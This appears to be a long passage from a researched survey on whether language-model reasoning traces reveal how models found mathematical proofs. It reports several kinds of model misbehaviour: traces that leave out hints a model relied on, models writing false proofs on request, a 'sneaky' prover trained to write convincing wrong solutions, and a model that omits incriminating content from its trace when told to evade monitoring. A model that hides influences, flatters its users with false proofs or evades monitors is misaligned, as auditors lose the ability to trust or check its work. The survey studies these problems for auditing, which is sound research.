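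Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked for text that a model writes after it has settled on an answer, which is a more common problem. At the end of each step, they converted the network's internal state into probabilities for the next token. If the correct answer had a probability above 30%, they counted the model as committed to it. They then checked whether the answer had already appeared in the trace.

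Suppose a trace has ten steps, and the model is committed to an answer from step 3 but first writes it in step 8. The internal state and the trace agree on steps 1 and 2, when neither contains the answer, and on steps 8 to 10, when both do, so the agreement is 50%. Across nine models and seven sets of problems, agreement averaged 61.9%. On the mathematics problems, it ranged from 52.6% to 73.8% depending on the model.

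In 58% of the mismatches the researchers detected, the model kept writing although its commitment to the answer was barely changing. Replacing the text of such steps changed final accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. If the model had already settled on its answer when it wrote that it had verified the result, a reader can learn little from that remark about whether a failed check would have changed the answer. The check may still be valid, and a reader can repeat it.

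The 61.9% figure doesn't measure how much of a trace is true. The method tracks only the correct answer, so it can't detect when a model settles on a wrong one. It is also hard to apply to a proof, which isn't a single number or word. A model might predict with high confidence from the start that a theorem is true and still need most of the trace to work out why.

### Training models to put more in the trace

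Faithfulness can change as a model learns. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) trained small models on symbolic tasks. Early in training, the models often gave correct answers while skipping or contradicting their own steps. With more training, their steps and answers became consistent.

Ordinary training can also make traces less informative. The experiments in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* include arithmetic problems with a hint that was right 75% of the time, so a model could score about 75% just by copying it. With standard reinforcement learning, the model learned to copy the hint, and it increasingly followed wrong hints while rarely mentioning them.

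The researchers tried four changes to how the model learned from its attempts, without changing the reward. One blocked the direct route from the question to the answer during updates, so the model had to get its information through the trace. Another let only the trace, not the question or the answer, shape what the model learned. All four made the model mention the hint much more often, and the last also made it more accurate when the hint was wrong.

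More frequent mentions of the hint could be superficial, so the researchers changed the hinted number in either the question or the trace and measured which change affected the answer more. After standard training, changing the question had more effect. With three of the new methods, changing the trace had about as much effect or more.

They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on general mathematics problems without any hints, and added wrong hints only afterwards. The method that learned only from the trace produced a model that was as accurate without hints as one from standard training, and that followed wrong hints about as often. With standard training, the model became less likely to reveal a hint's influence as training went on. With the new method, about 90% of the traces that followed a hint at least implicitly reflected it, which made it easier for a reader to notice when the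 model had been misled.

This is encouraging for audits, although a planted number is easy to spot in a trace. It is an open question whether the same training would make a model disclose a vaguer influence, such as a belief that a conjecture is probably true.

### Are traces more reliable when a model needs them?

Many hint tests use questions that the model could answer without a trace. Some researchers therefore argue that traces are more trustworthy on problems too hard to solve without them. Du and colleagues cite 2025 work by Emmons and colleagues to support this view.

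A network can do only a limited amount of computation for each token. If a calculation needs more sequential steps than that allows, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Pengmei and colleagues tested models on chains of facts, such as where Alice works, which city the company is in, and which country that city is in. On people and places that hadn't appeared in such chains during training, models that wrote out the intermediate steps were right every time, while models that answered directly were never right.

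Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, found similar evidence inside a network. They inserted flawed steps into traces in which Qwen3-4B judged whether requests to a music assistant were safe. The effect on the model's internal state soon faded in easy cases but lasted in hard ones, where the flawed steps also made the model's verdicts worse.

This argument applies to at least part of the trace behind a research proof. The search in the unit distance trace is too long for any model to carry out between one token and the next, so some of the written work must have been necessary. But it doesn't follow that all of it was, or that the necessary parts mean what they appear to mean. The models trained on shuffled traces needed their traces to solve the harder problems, even though those traces were partly gibberish.

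Li, Yang and colleagues also found evidence against a simple version of the argument. Traces tended to agree less with the model's internal state in the settings where they improved accuracy most. The two findings are compatible, because a model may need the first few steps of a trace and then keep writing long after it has the answer. If so, a model can need a trace to reach its answer even though much of the text has no effect on that answer.

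For research proofs, the argument's most important limit is that it covers long calculations better than choices. Deriving a bound over several pages takes many dependent steps, so the model has to write some of them down. Deciding to look for a counterexample, or to drop an approach that seems unpromising, may take almost no computation. A belief absorbed in training could influence such a decision without appearing in the text. The model could also recall a familiar function without writing down what led to it, which may be how GPT-5.4 Pro came to use the von Mangoldt function for primitive sets. Necessity therefore gives an auditor some reason to trust the derivations in a trace, but much less reason to trust that the trace includes the motives behind the search.

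Resampling could test this directly, but none of these studies used it on a research proof. Testing a whole trace of 1,000 steps, with 50 restarts at each step, would take 50,000 runs. GPT-5.4 Pro took 80 minutes to find its proof about primitive sets, so a restart from a random point would take about 40 minutes on average. Running them all one after another would take nearly four years.

Testing a few chosen passages is more realistic. For the unit distance problem, someone with the raw trace and access to the model could restart the model 50 times from just before the turning point and 50 times from just after it, then count how many runs in each group go on to use number fields of growing degree. A large difference would show that the passage mattered. If most runs found the idea either way, the passage that looks decisive to a reader would be one of several routes to it.

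### What a step's presence or absence tells an auditor

If a passage is in the raw trace, the model produced it, and everything the model wrote later could draw on it. The passage is good evidence that an idea had come up by that point in the search, though the idea may have come up earlier without appearing in the trace. The passage isn't evidence that the idea influenced the proof, which takes resampling or a similar test to establish.

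Some kinds of statement in a trace deserve more trust than others. An auditor can check a calculation or a deduction directly. An admission that the model relied on a hint or a guess is fairly strong evidence, because a model is unlikely to invent one. A claim to have done something, such as examining all the constraints, should count only if the trace shows the work. The stated reason for a choice is the weakest evidence, since the model may have written a plausible reason for something it would have done anyway.

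The absence of a step is usually harder to interpret. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that some influence affected the search. Suppose also that the influence would appear in the trace 25% of the time if it was real, and never otherwise. If it doesn't appear, the probability falls only to 0.375/(0.375 + 0.5), or about 43%. If real influences appeared in the trace 90% of the time, as with the best training method above, the same absence would reduce the probability to about 9%. How much an auditor can learn from an absence therefore depends on how often that model's traces show that kind of influence, and there are no published estimates of this for research mathematics.

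If neither the trace nor the proof justifies a step, the model may have worked out the justification without writing it down, or it may have guessed. Either way, the proof has a gap that someone has to fill, so the auditor doesn't need to know which happened.

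## Human bias in the models themselves

Researchers can add a hint to a question or remove it, but they can't remove the beliefs and habits of mathematicians that a model absorbed from its training text. They can, however, change a problem so that such a habit leads to a wrong answer, then check whether the trace mentions what went wrong. These experiments are the most direct test of whether reading traces can reveal human bias.

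The bias can take at least four forms. A model may accept a false statement because the user asserts it, use a familiar method that no longer works, rely on familiar names instead of structure, or assume that a widely believed conjecture is true.

### Proving false statements on request

Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, measured how often models "prove" false theorems. They took problems from 2025 mathematics competitions and had GPT-5-mini turn each one into a plausible but false statement. An International Mathematical Olympiad medallist then refined the results and threw out the obvious ones, leaving 501 problems. The researchers prompted the tested models to prove each statement but to admit any uncertainty.

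GPT-5 wrote supposed proofs of 28.5% of the false statements, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so for 70.1%. The table covers the 318 problems that originally asked for a proof, and groups them by whether the model could solve the true version.

| Model | All | True version solved | True version not solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.4% | 20.8% | 47.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.0% | 32.2% | 54.8% |
| Grok 4 | 44.0% | 41.0% | 44.8% |
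| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 67.0% | 57.3% | 70.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 78.6% | 55.6% | 83.3% |

Most models accepted false statements more often when the problem was too hard for them. That is worrying for research, where the problems are hard by definition.

To check that the prompt was responsible, the researchers asked a small model, Qwen3-4B, to prove the negation of each false statement, and it attempted a proof 97.7% of the time. They conclude that the model argues for whichever side the user asks for. But the test counted attempts rather than valid proofs, so it doesn't show that the model could identify the true side.

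The user's authority may not be the main cause either, since presenting a false statement as a theorem seems to be enough. In another experiment, the researchers edited the conversation so that the model appeared to have proposed the false theorem itself. GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B behaved much as before, but the rate at which the weaker models accepted false statements rose by up to 15.6 percentage points.

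Some traces show this clearly. In one competition problem, people in a group keep throwing water balloons to their friends in a fixed rotation, and the game stops when someone holds two. If the game never stops, everyone has the same number of friends, but the false version of the problem asks for a proof that at least two people have different numbers.

Qwen3-4B's trace contains a counterexample with two people who are friends only with each other. They have one friend each and swap balloons forever, so the trace reaches the correct conclusion that the statement is false. The next step is a guess that the problem has a hidden assumption, such as a minimum of three people. That assumption wouldn't make the statement true, because three mutual friends also play forever if they all throw clockwise in odd rounds and anticlockwise in even ones. The final answer presents the false statement as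 proved.

In one geometry problem, GPT-OSS-120B's trace contains a derivation showing that a line passes through a different point from the one in the problem statement. The trace then introduces "a placeholder solution", and the final answer presents the false claim as true. Because the trace states the conflict, an auditor could have rejected the proof without looking for the faulty step. Petrov and colleagues often saw this pattern in open models' geometry traces but didn't count how many false proofs had traces that stated the conflict. They couldn't check the proprietary models because the full traces weren't available.

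Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, counted a similar mismatch between trace and answer. They asked Qwen3-32B a question, then challenged its answer eight times with remarks such as "Are you sure?" or a suggested wrong answer. On grade-school mathematics problems, the model rarely switched to a wrong answer. When it first did, the trace still reached the right answer in 32% of cases, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from 17% to 52%. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, the rate was about 50%. Comparing the trace with the answer would catch these cases, but in the others the trace no longer supported the right answer.

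The strongest models have since improved a lot. BrokenArXiv, a successor to BrokenMath, gives models false claims from research mathematics to prove. Since August 2026 it has used claims that recent papers refuted, including disproved conjectures. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Benchmarks* that none of GPT-6 Astra's 168 responses to the August edition claimed a proof. Of these responses, 77 described the statement as false and the other 91 reported that the model couldn't prove it.

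Other current models still have the problem. A model that always admitted failure would score 66.7%, but Gemini 4 Argon scored 39.8% on the October edition, so it must sometimes have claimed a false proof or changed the statement without saying so. The benchmark scores only the answers, so it can't show whether GPT-6 Astra looked for a counterexample in the 91 cases it left undecided.

### Familiar methods

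Researchers test for fixation on a familiar method by altering a well-known problem so that the usual solution fails. In *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), subtle changes to elementary-school problems often cut the scores of the best models of early 2025 by more than 60%. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) made harder changes to competition problems and showed models the original problem and its solution as an example. The example misled large models in 18–40% of cases and small ones in 4–15%, but it helped with some other problems, and the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

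Both studies found the effect by comparing answers. Two others looked at the written reasoning, with different results. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) worded simple counting questions to resemble famous paradoxes. In their traces, the models openly recognised the paradox and then applied its complicated solution to the trivial question, so a reader could see what had gone wrong.

*ReverseMath* (2026) includes an example in which the trace didn't show what had influenced the answer. The paper rewrote problems to ask for a different quantity, and models sometimes gave the answer to the original problem anyway. In one case the original answer was 20 and the new one was −1. The model correctly calculated 100 − 101 = −1, then wrote that a number of feet can't be negative and that 100 − |−1| = 20. A careful reader would notice that the last calculation should give 99, but only someone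 who knew the original problem could explain why the model had arrived at 20.

Research agents similarly tend to get stuck on their first approach. In *Thinking Like a Mathematician*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this "reasoning-chain overfitting". When an agent reaches a difficult step, it adds a condition that would make the step work, then spends the next round trying to prove that condition. Their system uses separate sessions to prove claims, work backwards from the goal and look for counterexamples, so the search for counterexamples doesn't start from the prover's assumptions.

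They used it on a question that Joseph Yukich asked in 1989. If n points are placed at random in a square, each with an equal share of sand, what is the lowest possible cost of spreading the sand evenly, and does that cost, divided by √(log n / n), converge to a single value as n grows? One approach is to cut the square into quarters and compare the scaled costs for n and 4n points. The search for counterexamples showed that this comparison isn't enough to prove convergence, even if the two scaled costs become arbitrarily close. For instance, 2 + sin(log log n) changes less and less between n and 4n but keeps moving between 1 and 3. The system changed its approach and eventually proved that the scaled cost does converge.

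Huang and colleagues report that a version without the three roles failed on two other problems, but that version ran under different conditions, so this is weak evidence that the roles made the difference. The system also records why it replaces each goal, so a reader can see when and why it abandoned a method, but not why that method had seemed natural.

### Names and wording

A model that sees the name `add_comm` can guess that the theorem is a + b = b + a without reading the definition of addition. Li (2026), in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, tested how much models depend on such clues, using the Natural Number Game, a set of 68 theorems that builds up arithmetic in Lean from basic axioms. Li scrambled the names into increasingly random strings across six levels, from no scrambling to complete scrambling, and left the logic unchanged. Each model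 tried every theorem five times at each level.

Scrambling significantly affected the accuracy of GPT-4o (p = 0.024) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (p = 0.0001), but not that of the three reasoning models: GPT-5 (p = 0.086), DeepSeek-R1 (p = 0.157) and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (p = 0.308). The p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if scrambling had no effect. GPT-5's p-value is low enough that names may still have affected its accuracy.

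All five models took longer with scrambled names. Li attributes this to having to reconstruct what the names had conveyed. Another possible reason is that random strings usually break into more tokens than ordinary words.

The models wrote a plan before each proof, but none mentioned the standard theory of arithmetic or tried to translate the strings back into familiar names. Only comparing the versions exposed the models' dependence on those names. This is probably typical, since a model working with familiar names has no reason to write that a name made the next step easier to guess.

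Changes of wording can also affect how a model begins. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) studied advanced problems that models had solved in their original form but failed after superficial changes. Giving the model the opening of an expert's solution, cut off at the first equation, often helped. In 90 cases the model solved the changed problem only with this opening, and in 28 only without it. Giving the model the opening of its own earlier solution made no clear difference. An auditor might therefore look closely at the start of a trace, although more than half of the failures remained even with the expert's opening.

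A model can score lower on a reworded problem for reasons other than reliance on the original wording. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-examined a well-known set of reworded school problems. One small model, phi-2, did worse on the new versions, but the difference disappeared when it could answer in code, which suggests that its weakness was arithmetic. For two other models, the researchers found no explanation except patterns learned in training.

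### Giving up on open problems

OpenAI had to tell its model not to dismiss the cycle double cover conjecture as unsolved. In *OpenFrontiers*, Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026) measured how early AI agents give up. They gave seven agents three hours for each of 50 research problems, 40 of which people or AI systems had recently solved. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two GPT-6 models stopped most attempts within minutes. They then resumed each session until the time ran out or the agent stalled. Without internet access, the number of solved problems rose from 0 to 4 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, from 2 to 7 for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 0 to 2 for GPT-6 Luna.

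The label "open" can't fully explain this, because Yao and colleagues had removed the lines that revealed each problem's status. An agent might still have recognised a famous problem, or stopped because the task looked long. Most of Claude's resumed attempts stalled while repeating that no progress was possible, which shows pessimism but not its cause.

Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, tried to prevent early stopping through the prompt. They first gave GPT-5.6 Sol, with web search, 200 conjectures chosen at random from recent papers. Some responses seemed to focus on reviewing the literature instead of working on the problem. The researchers then gave the 118 unresolved conjectures to GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, without web search, and told it not to stop because a problem was labelled open. Sol Pro proposed proofs or counterexamples for another 26, but it was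 also a stronger model and could build on the first attempt, so the instruction may not explain the added results.

Models can be too optimistic as well. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis, each of which it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. Its average forecast for the 87 that turned out to be suitable was 62%, but it settled only 9 of them, or about 10%. Keeping only problems with high forecasts tends to select overestimates, so the gap might be smaller on problems that somebody else chose. Still, the forecasts show that the model did not rate every open problem as hopeless.

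None of these studies tested a model on the same problem with and without the label, so they can't show that the label itself changes the search.

### Do models assume that conjectures are true?

Jenne and colleagues told the first model not to assume that a statement was true because somebody had conjectured it. Over three rounds, the last with GPT-6 Astra Pro, the models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. About 84% of these passed a check by another instance of the same model. Models will refute a conjecture when the prompt encourages it.

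This doesn't rule out a bias towards established beliefs. Many recent conjectures have no established expert opinion behind them, and some authors may never have looked hard for a counterexample. About 60% of the counterexamples that passed the check in the first two rounds were standard examples that a specialist would try early. Some, such as the trivial group, which has only one element, probably broke a condition that the authors had intended but not stated. In the third round, after most of the easy cases had gone, proofs outnumbered counterexamples by 11 to 6.

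A different prompt can push a model the other way. In *Less Is More* (2026), a model had to decide whether algebraic claims were true or false. Four prompts that gave it an explicit framework for reasoning all reduced its accuracy, mainly because it called more false claims true. It produced plausible arguments that fitted the framework even when a small counterexample existed. The test used only 50 problems, but it shows that a model's leaning towards proof or refutation can depend on instructions unrelated to what mathematicians believe.

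### An experiment on belief

No published study appears to have told a model that experts believe an open statement, that they doubt it, or neither, and then measured how each version changed the trace. The closest is the negation test in BrokenMath, which told the model what to prove rather than what experts thought. The missing experiment could work like this:

1. Choose open statements for which either a proof or a disproof would count as success. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a set of 68, although people or models have since settled some of them.
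2. Write three prompts that differ in one sentence: most specialists believe the statement, most specialists doubt it, or there is no settled opinion.
3. Run each prompt several times. In half of the runs, replace the statement with its negation and adjust the sentence about belief to match. Otherwise a habit of proving whatever is on the page could look like a response to expert opinion.
4. Hide every mention of expert opinion in the traces, then have readers who don't know which prompt was used mark each passage as an attempt to prove the original statement, an attempt to refute it, or neither.
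5. Compare the amount of text devoted to each.

Suppose attempts to refute the statement make up 40% of the marked text when the prompt is neutral, 25% when it says experts believe the statement, and 60% when it says they doubt it. Changing the stated expert opinion from belief to doubt then raises the share of visible effort spent on refutation by 35 percentage points.

The next step would be to count how many of the original traces give expert opinion as a reason. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of models that interpret images, has a useful criterion, which counts a trace as swayed if the model treats the user's belief as a reason to reconsider rather than as a hypothesis to test. If only one trace in ten met this criterion despite a 35-point shift, an auditor reading a single trace would usually miss the influence.

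The experiment would measure the effect of the added sentence more accurately with obscure conjectures than with famous ones, because a model may already know what experts think of a famous conjecture, and a neutral sentence can't remove that knowledge. Using conjectures settled after the model's training ended would show whether the sentence affected success as well as effort.

The cost depends on how long each run lasts. Testing 50 statements with three prompts and five runs each would take 750 runs. At the $300 limit that Epoch AI sets for its Erdős problems, they could cost up to $225,000. But the median first attempt in the study by Jenne and colleagues cost about $0.97, so 750 short runs might cost less than $1,000.

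### When following the experts is reasonable

A shift in effort would not in itself be an error. *FramingQA* (2026) defines a framing effect as a change in a model's responses when the wording changes but the evidence stays the same. If a prompt adds that most specialists believe a conjecture, the evidence does change, because specialists have often tested special cases and know related results. *On the mechanical creation of mathematical concepts* (2025) proposes that mathematicians work from a network of beliefs that they update as results come in, and that when their confidence in a statement drops far enough, they switch to trying to prove its negation. By that standard, it is sensible for a model to start by trying to prove a widely believed conjecture.

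Even a well-founded belief that a conjecture is true doesn't determine whether to look first for a proof or a counterexample, because a counterexample may be easier to find. Suppose a conjecture has a 90% chance of being true. If it is true, an hour spent looking for a proof succeeds 1% of the time. If it is false, an hour spent looking for a counterexample succeeds 15% of the time. The chance of success in the first hour is therefore 0.9 × 1% = 0.9% for a proof and 0.1 × 15% = 1.5% for a counterexample, so looking for a counterexample is the better first choice. After four hours of searching without finding one, the chance that the conjecture is false has dropped to about 5.5%, and looking for a proof becomes the better choice.

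An auditor should therefore pay more attention to how a model responds to what it finds than to whether it starts by looking for a proof or a counterexample. Dropping a search for counterexamples after several serious attempts have failed may be good judgement. Qwen3-4B's trace for the water balloon problem shows a real error, because the model wrote a proof after finding a valid counterexample.

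## Whether people can read traces, and whether they are given them

Petrov and colleagues could read Qwen3-4B's whole trace for the water balloon problem, but not the traces of proprietary models. A reader who has a full trace still needs to be able to follow it and have time to finish it.

### How well people judge written reasoning

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether training a model for correct answers makes its working harder to check (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024). They trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and they later became "largely unintelligible".

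The researchers then gave people 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. As the model's training went on, these judges became slower and less accurate, especially on problems that the model often got wrong. According to OpenAI, they made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the most heavily trained model as on solutions from less optimised models.

To make the solutions easier to check, Kirchner and colleagues repeated the following steps:

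1. Train a much smaller model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. Train the larger model, the prover, in two roles. The "helpful" prover earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the "sneaky" prover earns one for wrong solutions that convince it.
3. Add the new solutions to the verifier's training data.

By the end, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as those of the original model. The prover solved far more problems than it had at the start, but fewer than the model trained only for correct answers. The researchers call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax". The method also needed a verifier much weaker than the prover. With a verifier of the same size, the prover solved many problems but its solutions were hard to read.

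The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler with each round, and people got worse at spotting them. Kirchner and colleagues describe this part of the study as a possibly flawed pilot. All the tests used school problems and a strict time limit, so they don't show how well a mathematician would do with a week.

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared how useful a trace is for training with how easy it is for people to read. They used questions about which events in a passage happened at the same time, and trained four small models on each of four kinds of text. Three of the four models did best when trained on raw traces from DeepSeek-R1. A separate group of 25 people rated each kind of text from 1 to 5.

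| Text | Could follow each step | No major gaps | Mentally demanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw R1 trace | 3.46 | 3.33 | 4.65 |
| Summary of the trace | 4.54 | 4.54 | 2.87 |
| Explanation written afterwards | 4.28 | 4.26 | 2.92 |
| Correct trace written by a program | 4.84 | 4.72 | 2.31 |

People found the raw traces the hardest to follow. They also thought the summaries had fewer gaps, although the model that wrote them was told to use fewer than 100 words. A summary that short probably leaves steps out, so a reader's sense that nothing is missing isn't good evidence that a text is complete. The raters were recruited from an online platform and weren't asked to find errors. Mathematicians reading about their own field might cope better with a raw trace.

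### Whether current traces are still readable

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, an automatic rater gave traces from DeepSeek-R1 and three other models of 2025 scores above 99% for legibility on difficult tasks. This is a much more favourable result for R1 than in Bhambri and colleagues' study, but the tasks differed, so the results don't contradict each other. A model's rating also may not reflect how tiring a text is for a person to read. Three of the four models scored only about 95–98% for coverage, because their traces sometimes lacked part of the reasoning needed to reach the answer.

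Newer traces may be harder to read. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites work by Schoen and colleagues showing that some reasoning models use words in ways that look unnatural to people. When OpenAI reported a case of misbehavior by its AI agents, it printed "plain-language interpretations" next to extracts from their traces. But Google DeepMind describes the traces of its Gemini 4 Argon model as legible, even though it finds the model harder to monitor than earlier ones.

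A trace can also be readable but reveal less. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra has more control than its predecessor over what it writes in its trace, and is less likely to include incriminating information. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, so it has little direct bearing on mathematics.

A more important finding for a mathematical audit is that the set of tasks Astra can complete without any trace "is greatly expanded", according to an OpenAI statement quoted by Davies and Bearman. A model that can compute more before writing anything down can leave longer stretches of work out of its trace. An internal version of Astra found ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026).

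### How long a trace takes to read

The unit distance model produced hundreds of pages of working, according to Scientific American. Suppose the raw trace is 300 pages of 400 words each, or 120,000 words. Reading it at 200 words a minute, a plausible speed for ordinary prose, would take 10 hours. Reading it at 40 words a minute, which allows some time to check the mathematics, would take 50 hours.

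Some traces are probably much longer. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates very roughly that each result in OpenAI's October release took between 1 million and 20 million tokens. At 0.75 words per token, 1 million tokens is 750,000 words, which would take more than 60 hours to read at the faster speed. One person working full time would need more than 11 years to read that much for each of the 372 results counted in the paper.

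An auditor could search these traces for phrases such as "open problem" or "cannot be right", or ask a language model to find every passage that mentions expert opinion, since nobody would read all of them in full. Finding passages on a given subject should be easier for a model than judging which steps influenced the answer. A person can then quickly check each passage the model quotes against the original trace, if it is available.

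### What companies released in 2026

Companies have published much more evidence that their results are correct than about how their models found them.

| Result | Evidence for the result | Record of the search |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture, May | Proof and companion paper | Rewritten summary of the trace, and success rates |
| Cycle double cover conjecture | Proof | The prompt |
| Ten results, August | 249 pages of manuscripts, and Lean proofs of all ten | Accounts that a model wrote from the traces |
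| 377 results, October | Papers, some with Lean proofs | Prompts and short summaries for ten results |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Lean code and a four-page note | A timeline that Claude compiled |

*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) takes the figure of 377 from Quanta. That figure is from a later count of the October results, while Buzzard's figure of 722 is a count of papers. OpenAI called the ten summaries "reasoning traces", but Leech and colleagues object that they are only compressed accounts of the model's attempts.

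Readers can learn a lot from the prompts alone. OpenAI prompted the model to divide its work on the cycle double cover conjecture among up to 64 parallel agents, according to Scientific American. One agent's trace would have been only a small part of that search. But most of the October results came from a single prompt, so a prompt and a raw trace would cover most of what happened. A complete record for the Riemann hypothesis would have to include months of conversation between Alpöge and Claude.

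For the October release, Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, so it solved roughly 9% of them. Traces from the 3,600 or so unsolved problems would let readers compare successful and unsuccessful searches. For the August results, Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI disclosed the approximate cost of each success but not the number of failures.

### Why companies withhold raw traces

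Davies and Bearman give two main reasons for withholding traces. Competitors could train their own models on the traces, and a trace may contain dangerous information that the model leaves out of its final answer.

For mathematics, concern about competitors is usually a stronger reason to withhold traces than concern about misuse. A trace about points in the plane is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon, but it could help a competitor train a model to do mathematics. Bhambri and colleagues found that raw traces were better training material than summaries for most of the models they tested, which suggests that companies have a commercial reason to release summaries instead. People also find the summaries easier to read.

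A summary may be enough for a reader who wants only the main ideas. The nine mathematicians who wrote about the unit distance proof learned a lot from the rewritten version of its trace, including where the search appeared to change direction.

### What a summary leaves out

A summary is much weaker evidence about why a search went the way it did. The model that writes it usually knows which idea worked, so it may give that idea more space and cut attempts that seem irrelevant. This is a particular concern with the August accounts, in which the model "reconstructs how the proof came together", according to a description quoted by Willison. A reconstruction can be accurate, but a reader without the traces can't tell which parts the model took from them and which it inferred from the finished proof.

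Summaries also make it harder to learn from an omission. In the earlier example, a real influence appeared in the raw trace 25% of the time, so finding no mention of an influence lowered the probability that it was real from 50% to about 43%. If a summary keeps only one in five such mentions, a real influence appears there 5% of the time, and finding no mention lowers the probability only to about 49%.

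This can cancel most of the benefit of making models more open. Even if a model mentioned real influences in 90% of its raw traces, they would appear in only 18% of such summaries. If a summary didn't mention an influence, the probability that there was one would still be 45%, compared with about 9% if the raw trace didn't mention it.

Such losses can affect the main idea of a proof. The summary of GPT-5.4 Pro's work on primitive sets, for example, omits the function the proof depends on. A summary also rules out resampling, which requires the exact text.

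### Showing raw traces to selected outsiders

Davies and Bearman propose giving qualified outsiders access to raw traces under agreed terms. The outsiders could include government bodies, accredited researchers and evaluators who work inside the companies. Several developers have already shared raw traces with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, for a pilot study of risks. Davies and Bearman also want outsiders to see relevant details of a model's architecture, so they can judge whether the model still needs its trace for complex reasoning.

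The same arrangement could work for mathematics. A few number theorists could read the raw trace behind a major result and check the published summary against it. Competitors wouldn't get the text, but other mathematicians would have to trust the chosen readers. The company might also control who was chosen and what they could publish. It could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the trace on the day of the announcement, so that anyone who got access later could confirm that the text hadn't changed.

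Companies could also publish measurements of how readable and faithful a model's traces are. Davies and Bearman recommend five such measures and found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each report some but not all of them. The companies also use different tests, which makes their scores hard to compare. Such measurements would help an auditor decide how much to trust a model's traces in general, but they wouldn't show how the model found a particular proof.

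### Disclosure rules and records of human help

In June 2026, an interdisciplinary group published the Leiden Declaration, which sets out guidelines for using AI in mathematics. De Toffoli and Duede quote two of them, "adhere to principles of open science" and "affirm the humanity of authorship", and report that many people think AI companies have ignored such guidelines.

The first of these supports releasing prompts and traces, since other scientists are expected to share their methods and data. Mathematicians have never had to publish their notebooks, and a company could cite this in reply. But colleagues can question a human author about the work, while a model's later account of its own search is poor evidence of what it did.

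OpenAI disputes the second guideline in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, arguing that naming people as authors when AI generated the entire proof would misrepresent how it came about. The company says its staff helped prepare the manuscripts and take responsibility for their correctness, while its system produced the mathematical arguments. This is a reasonable position on authorship, but it also strengthens the case for disclosure. If credit should reflect how a proof came about, readers need some way to check the company's account.

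A record of the interaction between people and the model would help with this by showing whether a person suggested an idea, rejected a wrong proof or told the model to look for a counterexample. For its February 2026 attempts at the First Proof problems, OpenAI offered only a partial substitute, an appendix of prompt patterns and examples that "aim to simulate our manual interactions with the models". The appendix shows the kind of help people gave, but not which hint came before which idea.

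Full records take effort to keep and may expose private conversations or half-formed ideas that a mathematician wants to develop later. Stappers asked Claude to keep a log, but saving the conversation automatically would be more reliable.

According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study on how to publish, adopted procedures for revising and citing its October papers, and plans to improve the citations and exposition in future ones. Those changes should help people understand the proofs, but studying the searches for them would take different material.

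### Motivated proofs

Another proposal, in *Data for Mathematical Copilots* (Frieder, Bayer and colleagues, 2024), is to train models on records of how mathematicians work, as well as on polished proofs. These records include the search for examples, intermediate conjectures and analogies with other theorems. The proposed training data also includes "motivated proofs", an idea from the mathematician George Pólya in 1949, which give the reader a reason to try each step as well as showing that the step is valid.

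For example, a polished proof that the first n odd numbers add up to n² might begin with the identity 2k − 1 = k² − (k − 1)². Adding this up for every k from 1 to n makes all the squares cancel except n². The proof is complete, but a reader may wonder where the identity came from. In a motivated version, the writer would first calculate the sums 1, 4 and 9, notice that they are squares, and then work out how much each square exceeds the one before, which leads to the identity.

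This would address Nikhil Srivastava's complaint about the unexplained steps in the AI proof of his First Proof problem. The main practical difficulty is collecting the material. Frieder and colleagues point out that textbooks and articles usually leave out the intermediate stages of research, so mathematicians would have to record work they normally throw away.

Records of human work also contain human habits, so training on them could make a model more likely to start where people usually start. DeepSeek tried to avoid such limits with R1-Zero, but its traces were hard to read.

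The other objection is that a good motivation may not be the real one. In the example, small cases give a convincing reason to look for the identity, even if the model had memorized it. A model trained on many motivated proofs would probably get better at supplying such reasons. Its proofs would be easier to learn from, but an auditor would have less reason to treat a stated motive as evidence of what guided the search.

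### When a trace is written to please its readers

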